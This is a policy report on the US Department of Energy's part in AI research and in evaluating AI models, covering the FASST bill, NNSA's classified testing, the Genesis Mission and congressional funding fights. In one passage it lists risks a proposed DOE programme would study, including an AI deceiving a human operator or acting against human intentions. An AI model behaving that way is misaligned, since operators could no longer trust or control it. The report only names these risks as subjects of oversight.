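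Turk's statement praised DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, for building expertise that could both exploit nuclear technology and control its risks. But the commission is also a cautionary example. Congress abolished it in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. DOE inherited much of the research, and a separate commission took over the regulation.

No senator put this objection to Stevens. He could best reply that DOE would give its methods to regulators and leave the decisions to them. In her written statement, Fu offers another defence, that the government needs its own technical abilities because it cannot rely on outsiders for national security. She is right that people who have never built a large model may struggle to test one. That is a good reason to want experienced testers, but experience does not make them neutral. Commerce has a similar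 problem, because promoting American industry is part of its job.

Trust in the federal government was also in doubt. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley used his time to discuss radioactive waste that nuclear weapons work had left around St. Louis. He told Turk that the government had known of the contamination since the 1950s and 1960s and had lied to residents about it.

Classified testing makes trust more important because outsiders cannot repeat the work. Under the 2024 memorandum, DOE may share classified conclusions with Commerce staff who have clearances and a need to know. A company might learn that its model had failed without learning exactly why, and independent scientists might learn nothing. Barrasso gave senators a reason to worry about this secrecy in September 2024, when he said that DOE had received an unclassified report on counterintelligence at the laboratories,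 had classified it and was refusing to reverse the decision. He suspected that the department wanted to hide its failures. The hearing record contains no answer from Fu on this point.

NNSA can turn some secret knowledge into something a company can use. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it had worked with NNSA on a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share with the company, and Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in early tests. The classifier is the clearest public product of NNSA's work with AI companies. It helps a company notice dangerous questions, but it does not let outsiders check NNSA's judgement of what a model could answer.

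Companies also had no general duty to submit their models. The executive order made developers of the largest models report the results of their own safety tests, but did not require them to let DOE run its own. The memorandum has no legal force even between the two departments, and it commits no money. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed in August 2024 to give the AI Safety Institute access to their models. A voluntary system is weakest when a company fears a bad result, because the company can decline to be tested.

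### Congress looks to Commerce

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and DOE's duties under it lapsed. But the testing did not depend on the order, because NNSA had started earlier and the memorandum, though it mentioned the order, was based on older laws. The memorandum runs until August 2029 unless the departments end it.

Meanwhile, Commerce was becoming the centre of the government's testing. In November 2024 the department's AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce on national security risks that included DOE and ten of its laboratories. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. A month later the administration's AI Action Plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating leading models for national security risks, helped by agencies with relevant expertise.

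Hawley wanted DOE in charge instead, even though he had attacked the department two years earlier. In September 2025 he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would require the Energy Secretary to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Developers could not release a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold without taking part, and violations would bring fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would make cooperation mandatory, but it relied on the measure Fu had called imperfect. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted a "light" regulatory touch, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025).

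The main proposals of 2026 would put oversight of AI models in the Commerce Department. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft that would write CAISI into law under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. The director would oversee evaluations of both American and competitors' systems, giving Commerce a part in both jobs. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three more bills that had appeared by December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in Commerce with power to block dangerous models, but none had become law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, which Hashim and colleagues said would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

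The White House was also looking beyond DOE. Its new Super Intelligence Force gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The Director of National Intelligence led the force, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act also prefer private testers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Such firms would not be building rival models, but they might depend on the companies they judge for business, and they would still need the government's help with nuclear secrets.

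In 2023, Senator Maria Cantwell asked how to get DOE working with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that later housed the AI Safety Institute. Stevens replied that the two were already having good conversations. A bill Cantwell co-sponsored passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024. It would have authorised the institute and created testbeds with the national laboratories, according to a press release distributed by Public (2024). Under the bill, DOE's computers and weapons experts would have served an evaluator in the Commerce Department, which is close to what Stevens proposed when he offered the laboratories' methods to regulators.

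## The request for FASST money and what Congress did

Cantwell's bill gave the laboratories a supporting role in a Commerce Department programme, whereas FASST would have put DOE in charge of a much larger one. Turk announced FASST to senators in September 2023, and Stevens's written statement at the same hearing described its scale but not its cost. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), which Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, introduced on 10 July 2024, included a cost figure.

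As introduced, the bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion. An authorization permits a programme and may set a ceiling on its spending, but DOE gets no money until Congress also passes an appropriation. The proposed sum was much more than DOE's existing authorization for AI research, which PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §9461* lists as rising from $200 million in 2021 to $262 million in 2025, about a ninth of the annual amount the senators proposed. Manchin said the whole exascale computing programme had cost $1.8 billion. Axios' *Manchin's new AI research bill* (2024) said the bill would put DOE "at the center of the federal AI universe".

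### What the bill contained

Under the bill, DOE would prepare scientific data for training AI, obtain new computers, develop models, and adapt those models to particular problems in science, energy and security. The computing work included testbeds, where researchers could try new chips, software and algorithms. DOE would have three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science and national security.

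National laboratories would compete to host at least eight research centres, each receiving at least $30 million a year for five to seven years. DOE would also run a programme to evaluate and reduce AI risks, consulting the Commerce and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies. The programme would start by listing dangers, such as AI helping to design nuclear weapons, writing malware, deceiving a human operator or acting against human intentions.

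Nearly all of this matched something in the laboratories' testimony. Stevens had asked for foundation models, curated data and better ways to assess AI, and Tourassi had described research centres each spanning several laboratories. The bill also required DOE's strategic plan to be consistent with the laboratories' 2023 report and with a second report, on energy, from 2024. It cited the reports but not the hearings, so the testimony itself may have added little.

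Stevens had wanted about 1,000 people concentrated on a few models. The bill instead called for 500 new researchers and spread at least a tenth of the money over eight or more centres. The committee's revised text also directed DOE to consider geographic diversity when choosing the centres, and to devote at least one to applied energy. Spreading the money was a sensible way to win votes and keep 17 laboratories interested, but it made concentrating talent harder. DOE could still have put most of the remaining money into one large project, since the bill left that choice to the Energy Secretary.

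The bill defined a foundation model partly by its ability, or potential ability, to do well at tasks that pose a serious risk to the country. President Biden's 2023 order had used almost the same words to describe potentially dangerous models. Read literally, the bill directed DOE to build excellent models of that kind. The drafters probably copied the wording without intending this, but DOE would have needed its risk programme for its own models as well as for other people's.

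Manchin put a letter of support from four chip companies (AMD, Arm, Intel and Micron) and Hewlett Packard Enterprise into the hearing record in September 2024. All five could expect to sell more if DOE bought more computers, and AMD and Intel had already supplied the processors for Frontier and Aurora. Neither Nvidia nor any developer of the leading models signed. The Energy Sciences Coalition, which lobbies for DOE's research budget, also backed the bill. These suppliers and likely recipients knew the programme well but had little reason to ask whether it was worth $12 billion.

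### How far ahead was China?

The main argument for spending so much was competition with China. In September 2023 Manchin said annual Chinese investment in AI would pass $26 billion by 2026, while the US government was spending about $3.3 billion a year. He did not say that the Chinese figure covered only government money, and his US figure left out spending by American companies. A year later he told his committee that the US government did not trust China's reports of its spending, and he brought a chart of published research instead.

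The chart ranked countries by their share of high-quality research papers. According to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's hearing record, it showed China leading the United States by 37% to 13% in AI and by 31% to 15% in advanced data analytics. The United States led by 34% to 15% in quantum computing, and narrowly in high-performance computing, which is DOE's speciality. Manchin took the AI figures to mean that China had "37 percent more capabilities", but shares of research papers are weak evidence of which country had the better AI systems.

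When Hoeven asked who was ahead, Kaushik, the outside policy analyst on the panel, said that no single measure gives a perfect picture and that counts of papers are mainly a guide to basic research. He thought American developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were "undisputedly in the lead" in the capabilities of the most advanced models. But he warned that DeepSeek's models were already very competitive and that a new Huawei chip beat Nvidia's older A100 on several measures.

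Counting papers works badly for commercial AI because companies often keep their best methods secret, and a company that trains a better model without publishing adds nothing to the count. The measure is more useful in fields such as materials science, where most researchers publish.

Five months later Mason cited a similar ranking from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research group that tracks 64 critical technologies. He reported that China led in 57 of them and the United States in seven. In 2003–2007 the United States had led in 60 and China in three. In the same statement he said that US companies led the world in AI, though by a margin "measured, at best, in months". The two claims are compatible because the ranking measures research across many fields, while the estimate of months concerns companies' AI. That estimate has held up well, since the best Chinese models were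 still some months behind the best American ones in late 2026.

Neither fact directly supports funding FASST. If American companies are ahead, the government could buy from them, and if American science is losing ground generally, it may need money for many things besides AI. Mason had a better argument, that China was probably ahead in adapting AI for national security. He gave no evidence for this in his open testimony, and perhaps could not.

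Kaushik also pointed to immigration as a cheaper way to compete. He said that 59% of top-tier AI researchers worked in the United States, but only about a fifth of them had earned their first degree there. A recent study had found that more than half of the AI PhD graduates who left the country gave immigration rules as a reason. Senator King called this "just crazy" and wondered about attaching a green card to every diploma. The FASST bill included money for training Americans but did not cover visas.

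### Was the National Science Foundation already doing this?

At the September 2024 hearing, Manchin asked Fu whether Congress, through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, had paid the National Science Foundation (NSF) to recreate what DOE already had. The NSF, which mostly funds university research, was leading a trial of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme to give researchers computing power and data.

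Fu declined the invitation. She said that the NSF trained people and gave grants to institutions across the country, while DOE took on problems that needed large teams and large machines. She called the two roles "very, very complementary". DOE had kept Oak Ridge's older Summit supercomputer running longer than planned so that NAIRR users could use it. Gleason agreed with Fu, and said that many researchers had signed up for Summit and that Oak Ridge's specialists helped them use it. He said the NSF provided access "for the masses" and the laboratories provided world-leading capability.

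Summit is good evidence for this reply, since one agency lent the machine to the other's programme and neither had to buy a second one. But the FASST bill departed from Fu's division of labour, which left education and training to the NSF. It reserved at least 10% of its money, or $240 million a year, for that work, including new degree and certificate programmes at universities and community colleges. The bill also provided for shared datasets and computing, which NAIRR was meant to supply. Careful management could have dealt with this overlap.

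As in 2023, nobody from the NSF was there to give its view. Before closing, Manchin told the witnesses that he had not meant for them to disparage a sister agency and that they should not feel "muffled".

### Foreign researchers and the risk of theft

Barrasso supported DOE's work on AI but doubted that the laboratories could protect it. At the 2023 hearing he asked Turk whether the benefits of employing Chinese nationals outweighed the documented risks. Turk answered that DOE placed extra restrictions on six sensitive technologies, including AI, according to Taylor, and that foreign-born scientists had long been important to American research.

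A year later Barrasso cited a report from Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company. According to his summary, the Chinese Communist Party had targeted more than 160 Chinese nationals who worked at Los Alamos between 1987 and 2021, and they had helped China's military programmes after going home. He also asked why DOE still worked with researchers at the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of Chinese universities with close military ties. Fu said that DOE "as a government agency" had no continuing bilateral cooperation with them. That answer did not cover individual scientists, who can write papers with colleagues in China without any agreement between institutions. Kaushik thought that nobody with taxpayer funding should work with researchers at those universities, but said DOE was ahead of other agencies on research security.

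The numbers that the four laboratory directors gave Harrigan in February 2025, as printed by the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, do not all count the same people:

| Laboratory | Number given | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | About 50 | Foreign nationals from China |
| Los Alamos | About 100 | Citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran together |
| Livermore | Just under 60 | Chinese citizens who are not permanent US residents |
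| Argonne | "A few hundred" | Chinese citizens, among about 700 foreign nationals from all countries |

These figures can't safely be added together or used to compare the laboratories, except to conclude that Argonne had many more Chinese researchers than the others. Mason and Budil said they were working to comply with a new defence law that restricted access to the weapons laboratories for citizens of the four countries in Mason's figure. Mason expected that figure to fall.

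The directors described several safeguards. Kearns said that Argonne vets foreign nationals who want to visit or collaborate and reviews proposed partnerships with foreign companies. Los Alamos and Livermore bar foreign nationals from classified work. None of the four directors reported a confirmed case of espionage among current staff, though Mason acknowledged older cases at Los Alamos, going back to Klaus Fuchs in the 1940s.

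This addresses spying, but Barrasso's complaint was partly about scientists who do unclassified work, return to their own countries and use what they learned. They may have broken no rule. When Hoeven raised this with Fu in 2024, she admitted that the laboratories "can't control where people go". They can only limit what people see while there. Gleason said that in his experience Oak Ridge lost far more people to American companies than to other countries.

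FASST would have made data theft more serious, because a large, well-organised collection of scientific data is more useful to a thief than the same data scattered over 17 laboratories. The committee's revised bill partly addressed this concern. It required DOE to restrict and secure its datasets as well as distribute them, and added vulnerability to cyber attack to the list of AI risks. Kaushik had also warned of a gap in the rules for research that laboratories carry out with companies, and that gap would matter more as DOE turned to industry for its AI.

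### The bill dies and a different programme begins

Manchin's committee sent the revised bill to the full Senate on 21 November 2024. FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) records no vote, and the bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Manchin left the Senate at the same time. A House bill from September 2024 also lapsed. It would have provided $300 million a year from 2025 to 2030, an eighth of the Senate bill's annual figure, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

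Passing the Senate bill would not have guaranteed the money. Weber complained at the February 2025 hearing that Congress had still not appropriated as much for science as it had authorized in 2022.

The budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 did give DOE some new money for AI. It appropriated $150 million for the laboratories to work with companies on preparing DOE's scientific data, and for early work on "self-improving" AI models for science. It gave the NNSA another $115 million to use AI to speed up its nuclear security work. Together these one-off sums were about a ninth of what the Senate bill would have authorized for a single year.

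An executive order in November 2025 created the Genesis Mission and required DOE to build a platform combining its supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. DOE had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific and technological challenges, and 270 days to show a first version of the platform working on at least one. Gil told the House science committee on 10 December that the aim was to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

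Genesis kept FASST's scientific foundation models, work on data, large computers and three purposes of science, energy and security. Like FASST, it put DOE in charge. It gave companies a bigger role from the start, and DOE later set up a consortium of companies, universities and all 17 laboratories, according to the University of Washington.

The order dropped the eight research centres, the target of 500 new researchers and the guaranteed share for education, though it provided for fellowships and internships. It also left out the programme to evaluate the risks of AI. Its security rules were meant to protect the platform, and the administration had already given the Commerce Department the job of evaluating leading models. Because Genesis began as an order, it lacked the five-year authorization that Manchin and Murkowski had wanted.

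Any president who asked DOE for an AI programme would probably have got one that used DOE's computers, data and laboratories, which is a simpler explanation for the resemblance than the laboratories' testimony. The directors may have helped to make the idea respectable in both parties, but the public record does not show how much.

### Who will pay for Genesis?

Congress passed DOE's regular 2026 budget in January 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) puts it at $49.1 billion, including $8.25 billion for the Office of Science. These totals cover everything from particle physics to cleaning up nuclear waste, so they do not show what DOE spends on AI.

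The administration's request for 2027, sent to Congress in April 2026, asked for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would oversee Genesis. The administration proposed to take the money from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law. It also proposed to cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* describes the $1.2 billion as a reallocation from that office, which would mean much of the AI money came from other science.

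House appropriators rejected the plan in May with a bill that gave the new office no funding and raised the Office of Science to $8.53 billion. They strongly supported the goals of Genesis, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. But they told DOE that Genesis projects must fit the purposes for which Congress had provided the money. DOE could therefore pay for AI out of its existing computing and science programmes, as long as the work served those programmes. Picon (2026), in *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill*, still thought the bill would make DOE more focused on weapons, AI and computing than ever.

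| Proposal or law | Amount for AI | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Existing DOE authorization, 2021–2025 | $200 million a year, rising to $262 million | Authorized |
| Senate FASST bill as introduced, 2024 | $2.4 billion a year for five years | Lapsed |
| House DOE bill, 2024 | $300 million a year, 2025–2030 | Lapsed |
| Budget law, July 2025 | $265 million in total, including $115 million for the NNSA | Appropriated |
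| Request for the new AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion, including quantum research | Requested; left out of the House committee's bill |

The House committee's bill was not yet law, and the Senate could still restore the office. In late 2026 FYI reported that decisions on science spending were on hold until the lame-duck session, between the November elections and the arrival of new members in January.
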